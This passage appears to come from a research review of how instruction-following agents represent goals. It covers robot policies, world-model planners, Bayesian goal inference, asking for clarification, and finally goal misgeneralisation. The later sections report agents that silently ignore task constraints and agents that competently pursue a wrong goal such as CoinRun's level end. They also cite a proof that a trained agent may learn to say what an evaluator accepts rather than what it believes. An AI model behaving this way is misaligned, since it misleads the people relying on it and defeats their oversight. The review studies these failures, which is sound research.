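Many instructions take several steps, and the training data may contain each step without containing the whole sequence. One recording might show the robot opening a drawer, and another might start with the drawer open and end with a mushroom on the table. Getting the mushroom out of a closed drawer would then be a combination of scene and goal that the policy was never trained on. The policy would still open the drawer first if the code for "mushroom out" resembled the code for "drawer open".

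Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Representation Alignment*, add a loss meant to produce that resemblance. They use an encoder φ for present states, an encoder ψ for future states and an encoder ξ for instructions, and train on the sum of three terms:

L = L_imitation + L_contrast(φ(sₜ), ψ(sₜ₊ₖ)) + L_contrast(ψ(g), ξ(ℓ)).

The last term matches goals to instructions, much as GRIF does. The middle term matches each state to a state k steps later in the same recording, where k is random and averages about 20 steps, or four seconds. A scene with an open drawer can be followed shortly by either an open drawer or a mushroom on the table, so the term pulls the codes for both outcomes towards the code for that scene, and therefore towards each other. The policy receives only the camera image and the goal code, so this term can affect behaviour only by changing the goal codes.

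The robot learned from more than 50,000 recordings with 72,000 instruction labels, many more than GRIF had. On the ten tasks that required several steps, the full method had an average success rate of 79% with English instructions, compared with 26% for plain imitation from language and 10% for the method without the temporal term. The differences were not significant on the three single-step drawer tasks.

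The two versions share their data and architecture, so the drop from 79% to 10% comes from removing the temporal term. The baselines had only five attempts per task, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The paper labels the version without the temporal term "GRIF", but its equations for that version encode only the goal image. The 2023 experiments had already found that this works less well than encoding the change, so the low score does not show how well the original GRIF would perform.

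Myers and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the policy's error can grow when a task is longer than those in training. The proof assumes that the policy chooses its actions through inferred intermediate states, which is close to what the experiment is supposed to show. In simulated tests with goal states instead of language, the method beat ordinary goal-conditioned imitation on four of five tasks that required combining short recordings. Success rose from 29% to 46% in one maze but fell from 25% to 17% on a task that involved moving a ball.

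As in GRIF, the instruction's code does not depend on the current scene. If the instruction is "put the food items on the plate", the code stays the same after each item is moved, and the policy has to use the current observation to determine what is still on the table. The experiment shows that a goal code can support tasks with several steps without depending on that observation.

### IFIG: an imagined goal for the current scene

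*Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) describes IFIG, an early system that computes its goal from the instruction and the current image. A simulated robot arm pushes small pucks around a table. An encoder compresses the camera image into six numbers, zₜ. A goal generator combines zₜ with the instruction and outputs another six numbers, z_g, which describe how the scene should look next. A controller then moves the arm to bring the scene closer to z_g. The controller never receives the instruction, so IFIG has the two-stage form of a latent-goal agent.

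The parts learn separately. The encoder learns to compress and reconstruct images. The controller practises reaching arbitrary goals, with the reward −‖z − z_g‖, the negative distance between the current code and the goal code. The goal generator learns last, from instructions, with a reward that rises as the objects get closer to the positions described in the instruction. After about ten movements, the generator produces a new goal from the current image.

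Kanu and colleagues compared IFIG with agents that had no goal generator and with agents that received the objects' true positions instead of an image. An attempt succeeded if the objects ended up within 2.5 cm of their targets.

| Agent | One puck and a landmark | Two pucks |
|---|---|---|
| Image, no generated goal | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| True positions, no generated goal | 7.3% | 31.3% |
| True positions, generated goal | 8.1% | 19.5% |
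| IFIG | 18.3% | 32.2% |

Kanu and colleagues conclude that visual goals help. IFIG beat the agent that went straight from images to actions, but that agent also lacked IFIG's pretrained encoder and controller. The two agents given true positions are more alike, though their networks differ in size. Of those two, the one that generated a goal did about as well as the other with one puck and worse with two. IFIG's gain therefore seems to come at least partly from its pretrained encoder and controller. All the scores are for instructions the agents had trained on, 15 in one task and 22 in the other, so the experiment doesn't test generalisation to new ones.

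### LAGO: subgoals inside a world model

A world model is a network that predicts how the scene will change if the agent takes a given action. An agent can plan with one by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the sequence that ends closest to its goal. Most such planners need a picture of the goal. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* introduces LAGO, a system that replaces the picture with goals that the world model itself predicts from an instruction.

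A frozen image encoder turns each camera image into a latent state z, a grid of vectors that describes the scene. A single predictor works in two modes. Given an action, it predicts the next latent state. Given an instruction and a number ρ between 0 and 1, it predicts what the scene will look like when the agent is a fraction ρ of the way from its current point in the task to the end.

The training examples for ρ come from demonstrations. If a demonstration has G frames, the current frame is j and the future frame is k, counting from zero, then

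ρ = (k − j) / (G − 1 − j).

For instance, in a demonstration of 21 frames, frame 12 seen from frame 4 has ρ = 8/16 = 0.5. Both modes minimise the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the real one. The action mode learned from 50,000 individual steps, mostly random movements, and requires recorded actions. The language mode learned from 10,000 expert demonstrations and requires only video and an instruction.

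To act, LAGO predicts five subgoals from the current image, at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It tries 300 random sequences of ten actions in the world model, keeps the best 30, samples new sequences similar to those, and does this ten times. The cost of a sequence is

J = Σₖ λᵏ · ( −τ log Σₕ exp( −D(z̃ₕ, zₖ)/τ ) ),

where D is the mean squared difference between the predicted state at step h and subgoal k. When the temperature τ is very small, as in the experiments, the part in brackets is close to the smallest of the ten differences. A sequence therefore scores well if it passes near each subgoal at some point, and it doesn't have to stay there. The factor λ can give later subgoals less weight. LAGO predicts new subgoals every time it plans again.

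The hardest navigation test was Kingdom, a grid world with walls, four characters and water that ends the episode if the agent steps into it. The layout changes each time. An instruction might be "reach the left of the dragon". The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Agent | Path of 2 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 14 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from language | 90 | 56 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
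| Best planner with a goal image | 98 | 78 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| LAGO | 100 | 97 | 84 | 39 | 8 |
| LAGO with correct subgoals supplied | 100 | 100 | 98 | 76 | 39 |
| Separate dynamics model with correct subgoals supplied | 100 | 100 | 88 | 46 | 15 |

LAGO's lead over the imitation policy doesn't show how much its goal representation helped. Both agents learned from the same demonstrations and used the same image and language encoders, but the imitation policy had no world model, subgoals or planning. The planners that received a goal image also differed from LAGO in the number of targets, since they mostly steered towards one distant image while looking only ten steps ahead.

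On ten-step paths, LAGO never succeeded when it predicted only the final goal, but it succeeded 18% of the time with two subgoals and 78% with five. The planner evidently needed intermediate targets within reach as well as a final goal. Compared with runs given the correct subgoals, wrong predictions lowered LAGO's success rate by almost nothing on short paths and by 37 percentage points on 14-step paths.

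The methods in the last two rows of the table use the same subgoals and planning method, so they differ mainly in their model of what actions do. LAGO's model did better, 76% to 46% on paths of 14 steps, although the separate dynamics model had also trained on the actions in the demonstrations. Learning to predict subgoals from language seems to have improved LAGO's predictions about actions. This benefit of training on goals doesn't depend on using the predicted goals to act.

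LAGO did not outperform the imitation policy in every experiment. In a simple environment with two rooms, both succeeded every time. When a simulated arm had to move a cube over the two longest distances, the imitation policy succeeded in 45% and 40% of attempts, compared with 29% and 11% for LAGO.

LAGO also did better than planners that used a separate vision-language model to score how well each imagined scene matched the instruction. On six-step paths in Kingdom, the best of these planners, fine-tuned on the demonstrations, reached 53%, while LAGO reached 97%, even though the planner could simulate the true effects of its actions. On a manipulation task with a drawer, a window and a cube, the scores were closer, with 49% for the planner and 55% for LAGO, and the difference could be due to chance.

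### New wording, and what the subgoals contain

Another experiment tested LAGO's goal predictor on new wording. For 18 instructions from LIBERO-90, a set of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, a language model wrote alternatives ranging from "place the moka pot on the stove" to "lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner". LAGO predicted the final scene, and the prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real final scene than to about eight others from the same setting.

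LAGO identified the right goal every time with the original wording, 79% of the time with alternative wordings, and 57% of the time with the wordings furthest from the original. Chance was about 12%. A version of the same size that also learned from 310,000 captioned video clips scored 90% overall and 76% on the most distant wordings. This comparison isolates the effect of the added video and language data, because the architecture and action data stayed the same. It does not measure whether a robot would reach the goal.

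LAGO's goals are descriptions of whole future scenes, which a decoder can turn back into pictures. This makes them easier to inspect than a vector of 16 numbers. However, the goals would be unlikely to match in two rooms that differ only in the colour of a square, because the colour is part of the scene and LAGO has no bottleneck to remove it.

The experiments also don't test whether recomputing the subgoals from the current image helps, since every version of LAGO does so. A fair comparison would be a version that predicted its subgoals once, at the start, and kept them.

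Other recent systems compute goals from similar inputs but use them differently. *LaVA-Man* (2025) learns to predict a goal image from the current image and the instruction, then adds a network that turns the learned representation into an action. *StageWAM* (2026) predicts a representation of the next stage of the task, along with the next few frames. *PILOT* (2026) is closer to LAGO, but takes its subgoals from predicted video and uses a learned policy to suggest which actions to try first. *PILOT* compares planning with and without subgoals over the same number of steps, so looking further ahead can't explain any difference between them.

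The current image may not contain enough information to set the next goal. If a robot has to open a drawer, check inside and close it again, the drawer looks the same before and after the task. *CogWAM* (2026) addresses this by keeping a record of the robot's progress and giving it to the policy with the image and the instruction. The record serves the same purpose as a program that tracks the steps of a logical formula, except that the network has to learn when to update it.

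### JEPA Dots: keeping the instruction out of the dynamics

An instruction should change what a robot chooses to do, but not what a given action would cause. A bowl falls the same way whether the robot was told to put it on the stove or on a plate. But if a network mixes the instruction into all its visual features, its predictions may change with the wording. *JEPA Dots* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by building two pathways on top of a shared image encoder.

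The dynamics pathway turns the images from two cameras into codes without any access to the instruction. A prediction branch takes those codes and a pair of actions and predicts the codes two steps later. The task pathway starts from the same image features F but lets the instruction adjust them:

F̃ = F + γ(e) ⊙ F + β(e).

Here e is the embedding of the instruction, γ(e) scales each feature, and β(e) shifts it, a technique known as FiLM. For each camera, the network then combines the adjusted features with the instruction again to produce a vector called a goal token. The policy receives the goal tokens and the dynamics codes. Masks inside the network stop the prediction branch from reading the goal tokens.

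The training objective has three parts:

L = L_action + L_world + 0.04 L_reg.

L_world is the squared error of the predicted codes. L_reg keeps the dynamics codes spread out, since a network could otherwise make prediction trivial by giving every scene the same code. L_action teaches the policy to turn random noise into the demonstrator's actions. Training mixes a demonstrated action sequence A with noise ε to give (1 − s)ε + sA, where s is a random number between 0 and 1. The policy learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot acts, the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in eight small steps.

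The result is a plan of eight actions. The robot carries out two, looks again and computes new goal tokens. It doesn't use the prediction branch to plan, so predicting the future can help only by improving the features the network learns.

Pan and colleagues tested JEPA Dots on 40 simulated tasks from four LIBERO suites, all with instructions seen in training. It succeeded in 84.9% of attempts in the main experiment, but its average over three training runs, 81.9%, is the better estimate. That is slightly below the 82.8% published for SmolVLA, a model about six times as large, although the two evaluations used different procedures. Policies built on V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video model, reached about 69%, but they also used a different image encoder, training objective and image processing, so their lower scores are only weak evidence that goal tokens help.

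The closest test of an observation-dependent goal compares three versions of the network that build their goal tokens from different inputs. All three use the same form of L_reg. The scores are success rates in per cent, each from one training run.

| Goal tokens computed from | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 84.5 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 39.0 | 74.2 |
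| Instruction and current image | 91.2 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 56.2 | 81.7 |
| Instruction and current image, with FiLM | 90.4 | 91.8 | 86.3 | 57.4 | 81.5 |

Adding the image raised overall success by 7.5 points, which exceeds the variation of up to 5 points between training runs of the full system. But it made no difference in the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene and the robot has to rely on the instruction to identify the task. The gains came in the other suites, where the scene often indicates the task. The image-based goal tokens also give the policy a second set of visual features, so they may have improved the robot's perception without improving its representation of the goal.

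Combining the instruction and image in the goal token was enough. Mixing them earlier with FiLM, which lets the instruction adjust the visual features, did not help on average. Over three training runs with the better form of L_reg, the robot scored 81.9% both with and without FiLM. FiLM improved performance on 16 of the 40 tasks and worsened it on 20. In a small test with two possible goals per scene, the robot achieved both goals in 50 of 60 scenes with FiLM and 56 of 60 without it.

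### JEPA Dots and the two-stream design

Like the two-stream network that León and colleagues tested in grid worlds, JEPA Dots has one pathway that never receives the instruction and another that forms the goal.

However, the grid-world network's state vector learns only from the agent's rewards, while the dynamics codes in JEPA Dots also have to predict what comes next. The prediction task gives the instruction-free pathway something useful to learn even if the goal tokens carry enough information to choose an action. JEPA Dots has no equivalent of the grid-world network's 16-unit bottleneck. Its two goal tokens are each 192 numbers wide inside the network, so they could hold a copy of the instruction and much of the scene.

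The separation in JEPA Dots also applies only to each pathway's inputs. Both pathways train the same image encoder, so learning to follow instructions can still change the features used to compute the dynamics codes. After training, the masks guarantee that changing the instruction cannot change the predictions for a given scene and pair of actions. Pan and colleagues confirmed that the difference in predictions was exactly zero.

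It is less clear whether the separation helps the robot. In the grid worlds, agents did worse on the largest maps when the state vector had access to the task. None of the JEPA Dots ablations tests the equivalent change, giving the dynamics pathway access to the instruction while keeping everything else the same. Pan and colleagues also did not train the same policy without the prediction loss, so we don't know how much learning the dynamics contributes either.

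## Ambiguous instructions

"Bring the cup" doesn't say which cup. If only one is in view, the scene settles the question, and an agent that combines the instruction with its observation can work out the goal. If there are two, the agent could understand every word, see everything on the table and still not know which one to bring. It then needs other evidence, such as what the person is doing, or it has to ask. (León and colleagues' grid-world agents never faced this problem, because their formal instructions were unambiguous.)

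### Inferring a goal from words and context

An agent can treat an instruction as evidence about what the speaker wants. By Bayes' rule,

P(g | ℓ, o) ∝ P(ℓ | g, o) P(g | o).

The prior, P(g | o), is how likely each goal is in this scene before the person speaks. The likelihood, P(ℓ | g, o), is how likely a person with that goal is to choose those words. Multiplying the two for each goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, P(g | ℓ, o).

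Suppose a cup, a bowl and a plate are on the table, and the person is equally likely to want any of them. Someone who wants the cup says "bring the cup" half the time and otherwise phrases it differently. Someone who wants the bowl or the plate says "bring the cup" by mistake 1% of the time. If the person says "bring the cup", the probability that they want the cup is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 96%.

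Suppose a second cup replaces the bowl, and one cup is red and the other green. People who want one of them usually mention the colour, and say just "bring the cup" 20% of the time. The probability that the person wants a given cup is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01), or about 49%. The agent can infer that the person almost certainly wants a cup, but not which one.

Context can break the tie. If the person has just poured tea into the green cup, the prior might be 0.8 for the green cup and 0.1 each for the red cup and the plate. The posterior for the green cup is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.02 + 0.001), or about 88%. The likelihood could change too, because people mention the colour less often when they think it's obvious which cup they mean.

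### When to ask

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c and always gets a correct answer. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − p)L > c.

If bringing the wrong object is five times as annoying as a question, the three cases come out as follows:

| Scene | Best guess is right | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
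| One cup | 96% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Two cups | 49% | 2.6 | 1 |
| Two cups, tea in the green one | 88% | 0.6 | 1 |

The agent should ask only in the second case. If either cup would do, L is zero and the agent should never ask. If a wrong guess could start a fire, the agent should ask even when it is nearly certain that its guess is right.

A goal vector that holds only the most likely goal can't support this decision, because it is the same whether the green cup has a probability of 49% or 88%. Averaging the possible goals is no better. LAGO, the robot planner that predicts future scenes from an instruction, learns by minimising squared error. If half of its demonstrations of "bring the cup" ended with the red cup and half with the green, its best prediction would be the average of the two outcomes, which may not correspond to any real scene.

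A vector can represent uncertainty in principle, for example by holding one probability per object. But training has to favor storing those probabilities, and the policy has to learn to use them.

### Inverse planning from words and actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that applies Bayes' rule explicitly. In the main test, a person in a grid world wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. The assistant watches the person move, hears one instruction, such as a request for a red key when there are three red keys, and has to help the person get the gem.

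CLIPS assumes that the person has made a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, follows their own part of it, and mentions some of the assistant's part. For each possible gem, it computes such a plan and estimates how probable the person's movements and words would be under it, using a language model for the words. If the person is walking towards the yellow gem and only one of the red keys is useful for reaching it, that key becomes the most likely meaning of "the red key".

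The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, if it has stood still so far, it might conclude that the goal requires no help.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals, without first settling on one goal. In one problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that gives access to both the blue and the green gem, because the person may want either.

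Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 of these problems and gave 15 to each of 100 people, who judged what the person in each problem wanted and how the assistant should help.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision in choosing how to help | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
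| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

No method could reach a probability of 1, because the goal is ambiguous in some problems. The comparison between versions of CLIPS is the most useful because it shows how much words and actions each contribute. In a second test with household tasks, the full system gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

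GPT-4V's low score is weak evidence about neural networks in general. GPT-4V is an old model, and it received a picture of the final moment, while CLIPS received an exact symbolic description of the world and a planner programmed with its rules. CLIPS also has to enumerate every possible goal, which would be impractical in an ordinary home, and it cannot ask questions.

CLIPS uses a distribution over goals that depends on both the instruction and the scene, which lets it resolve ambiguous instructions without a learned goal vector. A latent goal would have to carry similar information to do as well on these problems.

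### Learning hidden formulas from behaviour

CLIPS starts with a list of possible goals. Two other systems learned what instructions mean from examples of people's sentences paired with the behaviour they describe. Both translate English into temporal logic without being trained on correct formulas, so they have to infer the formula as a hidden variable.

In *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications*, Patel, Pavlick and Tellex (2020) gave a guessed formula a reward of 1 if the recorded path satisfied it and 0 if it didn't, which they checked by formula progression. To get specific instructions, they showed annotators two paths on a map and asked them to describe one in a way that excluded the other.

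On maps of ten US cities, the resulting plans ended in the right place for an average of 80% of new instructions, compared with 69% for a network that predicted only the destination. On SAIL, an older set of indoor routes, the destination network did better overall (74% to 67%), but the formulas did better on instructions that contained words such as "until" (74% to 70%). Reaching the right place is weak evidence that the formula is right, because many formulas allow the same route.

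Wang, Ross and colleagues show how large that gap can be in *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*. Their system has to translate a sentence into a formula that accepts three recorded runs of a simulated robot. It gets more reward if a trained planner assigns those runs a high probability as a way to carry out the formula, and some versions also have to reconstruct the sentence. On machine-generated sentences, 81% to 85% of the learned formulas accepted all the runs, but only 2% to 9% were equivalent to the correct formula. A system trained on the correct formulas got 91% exactly right.

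A robot that always does something also does it eventually, so its behaviour never contradicts the weaker formula. Similarly, every run that satisfies "p and q" also satisfies "p or q". The planner's reward was supposed to favour the more specific meaning, but the correct formulas earned an average of 0.369, while those guessed by the best version of the system earned 0.392. More training on this reward would therefore not necessarily help. Increasing the number of example runs per sentence from three to seven raised exact matches from 2% to 14%.

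Around 80% of the formulas produced by Wang and colleagues' system accept the recorded runs. They describe this as being able to execute around 80% of commands successfully, but when the planner acted on the formulas, it succeeded in 29% to 43% of environments. The planner was part of the problem, since it succeeded in only 37% even with the nearly perfect formulas from the supervised system.

In these experiments, the training examples left the meaning open even when the sentence itself was clear. A latent goal trained only on behaviour could be ambiguous in the same way, and the ambiguity would be harder to notice because a vector is less readable than a formula.

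### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that lets a robot ask for help when it is unsure of its next step. A language model proposes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo uses labelled examples to decide how improbable an option must be for the robot to rule it out.

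The method is called conformal prediction. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, it works like this:

1. For each example, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct option from 1.
2. Sort the 400 results from lowest to highest and take the 341st, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341.
3. If that value is 0.7, keep every option with a probability of at least 0.3 in new situations.

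A new situation of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions in the ranking. The correct option therefore remains with a probability of at least 341/401, just over 85%. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter threshold, to allow for an unlucky set of examples. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks if there are several.

For instance, a person might say "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, both remain candidates and the robot asks which one the person means.

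In an office kitchen, a real robot using KnowNo completed 76% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their total probability is high enough, it completed 75% and asked in 81%. Without help, it completed 51%. When sorting toy food, a task with several steps, the robot using KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

KnowNo's guarantee doesn't require the model to recognise ambiguity. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options on the list, and KnowNo still met its target by asking for help 86% of the time. Some of those questions must have come from the model's limitations rather than from ambiguity in the instruction. The guarantee does assume that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects and that people answer correctly.

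Later work separates reasons for asking that KnowNo combines. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen instructions, distinguishes matters of preference, matters that common sense should settle, and matters of safety. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also considers whether the robot is able to do what the person might want. If it can't, it needs to learn a skill, and a clearer instruction won't help. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) points out that a robot can also move to get a better view before it asks.

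### Training an agent to ask

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues trained a simulated robot on almost exactly the two-cups problem (*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, 2025). The robot is given the instruction "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. It has to find them, ask yes-or-no questions about colour, place or size, and bring the right one. The "unseen tasks" require more questions than the training tasks, for example because there are four candidates instead of two.

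| Agent | Success, unseen scenes | Success, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| Small model, imitation | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o with a full text description and examples | 96.2% | 94.7% |

GPT-4o did very well when given a complete list of the objects and some worked examples. Its scores fell to 61.8% and 49.2% when it had examples but only a partial list, which it had to extend by exploring. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the candidate objects.

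A small model rewarded only for bringing the right object never succeeded. Extra rewards for intermediate steps raised its success rate to 34.9% in unseen scenes. It reached 89.8% only when another language model, which knew the right object, also rewarded useful questions. Agents trained never to ask did about as well as random behaviour.

These results show that agents can learn to ask useful questions, but not that they can tell when a question is necessary, because every task required at least one. The best agent also asked roughly 2.6 times as many questions as it needed, and Ramrakhya and colleagues found that success fell when they penalised extra questions more strictly.

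### What current agents do

Recent robot policies can fill in some missing information from the scene. In *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), the policy π0.5 succeeded 4.5 percentage points less often when the instruction gave the desired outcome instead of the action, and 15.2 points less often when it gave only the person's intent, so that the policy had to infer the physical goal.

When instructions are ambiguous or incomplete, an agent may appear to succeed while doing the task in a way the person would not have allowed. *AM-Bench* (2026) made parts of agents' tasks ambiguous or removed them. Task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was affected, but by only 2.1 points when a constraint was affected. However, compliance with the constraints fell to 46.6% when they were ambiguous and 4.7% when they were missing.

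Agents also misjudge when to ask for clarification. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a group of ambiguous tasks in which none of the tested models pointed out the ambiguity, and a clear task in which Claude Opus 4.7 asked for an account number it didn't need. *LHAW* (2026) concludes that current agents lack a reliable way to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

Some failures occur even though the agent has noticed the problem. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let the agents either act or ask. In some responses, the agent acknowledged that the task was missing and then chose an action anyway.

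Models do not always fail on ambiguous questions, however. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) took simple computer-generated scenes and added a duplicate of the object that a question referred to. On questions about an object's attributes, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned several candidates in 79% of its sampled answers, compared with 3% without the duplicate.

### Whether activations register ambiguity

A network that doesn't ask for clarification of an ambiguous instruction may represent the ambiguity but fail to use that information, or it may still need to learn to represent it. Two studies use probes to address this, though both concern questions rather than instructions to act.

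In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared questions such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with versions that added the country. Probes on three language models distinguished ambiguous from clear questions with 91% to 97% accuracy, and probes using only one to three neurons were nearly as accurate. Changing three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B made it decline to answer, or ask for clarification, on 52% of ambiguous questions it had previously answered directly.

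The probes may have detected the length of the question rather than its ambiguity. The clear questions contain extra words, so they are usually longer. Zhang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all T tokens (words or parts of words) in the question. Many language models have a few neurons with a huge, nearly constant activation c on the first token and small activations elsewhere. The average for such a neuron is about c/T, which shrinks as the question gets longer. That would explain why so few neurons sufficed and why the signal appeared within the first few layers. The change in behaviour shows that these neurons can affect whether the model answers, but not that they represent ambiguity. A fairer test would use clear and ambiguous questions of the same length.

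*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the two-cups problem with questions about images, such as what "the man" is holding when there are several men. A probe on one vision-language model identified ambiguous cases with 77.2% accuracy on the ClearVQA dataset and 93.8% on the AQuA dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Yet on ClearVQA, all three models tested almost never asked for clarification by default.

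They then tried to make the models respond to ambiguous questions by asking for clarification on ClearVQA and by answering for each candidate on AQuA. They told the models to do this and also used steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to encourage a kind of response. With both methods combined, the models responded this way to 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also to 66.3% of clear ones. When the probe's output determined whether to encourage or suppress the response, the rates were 73.6% and 17.0%. The share of all questions that the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

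This is fairly good evidence that activations can contain usable information about ambiguity that the model does not use by default. The researchers' probe connected that information to the behaviour. It is less certain what the information consists of. A language model created ClearVQA's ambiguous questions by removing or blurring details, so some of them might be recognisable from their vague wording alone. Ruling this out would require keeping the question the same while changing the number of matching objects.

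Neither probe shows which goals the model is considering. A signal that an instruction is unclear could prompt an agent to ask a question, but wouldn't identify what to ask about. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to look for the candidate goals. Its probes used a model's activations for each object in an image to detect whether the text referred to that object. They worked only when the text stating the task came before the image. Without that text, or with only a description of the objects, they performed at chance.

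Researchers could apply such a probe to "bring the cup" with two cups in view. If the probe marked both cups, the network would be representing both as possible goals. If it marked only one, the network would probably have guessed which cup was meant. To test whether a latent goal helps, researchers could train two robot policies on the same scenes with one or two cups, let both ask questions, and give only one policy a separate goal channel. None of the studies described here makes that comparison. The closest design is probably *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), in which a robot first resolves the ambiguity through dialogue, then combines the clarified instruction with its camera image to guide its movements. Its goal vector guides the robot only after the person has answered, so it never has to represent two cups at once.

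## Goals that training leaves undetermined

A robot can find out which cup a person wants by asking. The answer doesn't determine which rule the robot has learned for turning instructions into goals, because different rules can lead to the same rewards until something in the world changes.

### Two goal functions with the same rewards

Suppose a robot trains in a room with a red square in the bottom right corner and a green square in the top left. It earns 1 for reaching the square named in the instruction and 0 otherwise. Either of these functions of the observation o and the instruction ℓ could supply its goal:

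- f₁(o, ℓ): find the square of the named colour and go to it.
- f₂(o, ℓ): go to the bottom right if the instruction contains "red", and to the top left if it contains "green".

| Stage | Red square | Green square | Instruction | f₁ goes to | f₂ goes to | Reward, f₁ | Reward, f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | bottom right | top left | "go to red" | bottom right | bottom right | 1 | 1 |
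| Training | bottom right | top left | "go to green" | top left | top left | 1 | 1 |
| Later | top left | bottom right | "go to red" | top left | bottom right | 1 | 0 |
| Later | top left | bottom right | "go to green" | bottom right | top left | 1 | 0 |

f₁ and f₂ earn the same reward in training. Swapping the instruction in the training room wouldn't separate them either, since both respond correctly to the new instruction. But if the squares trade places in a fraction α of the training rooms, the average reward stays at 1 for f₁ and falls to 1 − α for f₂.

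*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. The paper proves that if a training method may output any agent that performs optimally under those conditions, it may output one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, because real training methods favour some solutions over others. In the paper's main example, an agent that answers questions earns the same reward for reporting what it believes as for saying what the evaluator will accept, as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes.

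### The first experiments

An agent that competently follows f₂ in the later rooms shows goal misgeneralisation. This differs from the problem of a badly chosen reward, because the reward was correct throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralisation with one of the earliest experiments, in which an agent learns to collect a coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin, though they missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.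 Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The same researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They rewarded another agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

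None of these agents received instructions, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes a case in which the model did. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a written instruction to give the value of an expression once it knew all the variables. The prompt also contained ten sample dialogues in which the model asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates the expression. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has none, Gopher output "What's 6?" before answering 8. The samples fitted two goals, "ask for what is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher's behaviour matched the second, even though the instruction ruled it out.

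An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contains the information needed to distinguish it from the right one. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it, and shields protect it. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, continued to collect shields in longer episodes after destroying all the monsters, even though they had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. Agents trained in 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, didn't have this problem.

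Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, as they acknowledge, so the examples don't show how common it is.

### How often the pattern has to break

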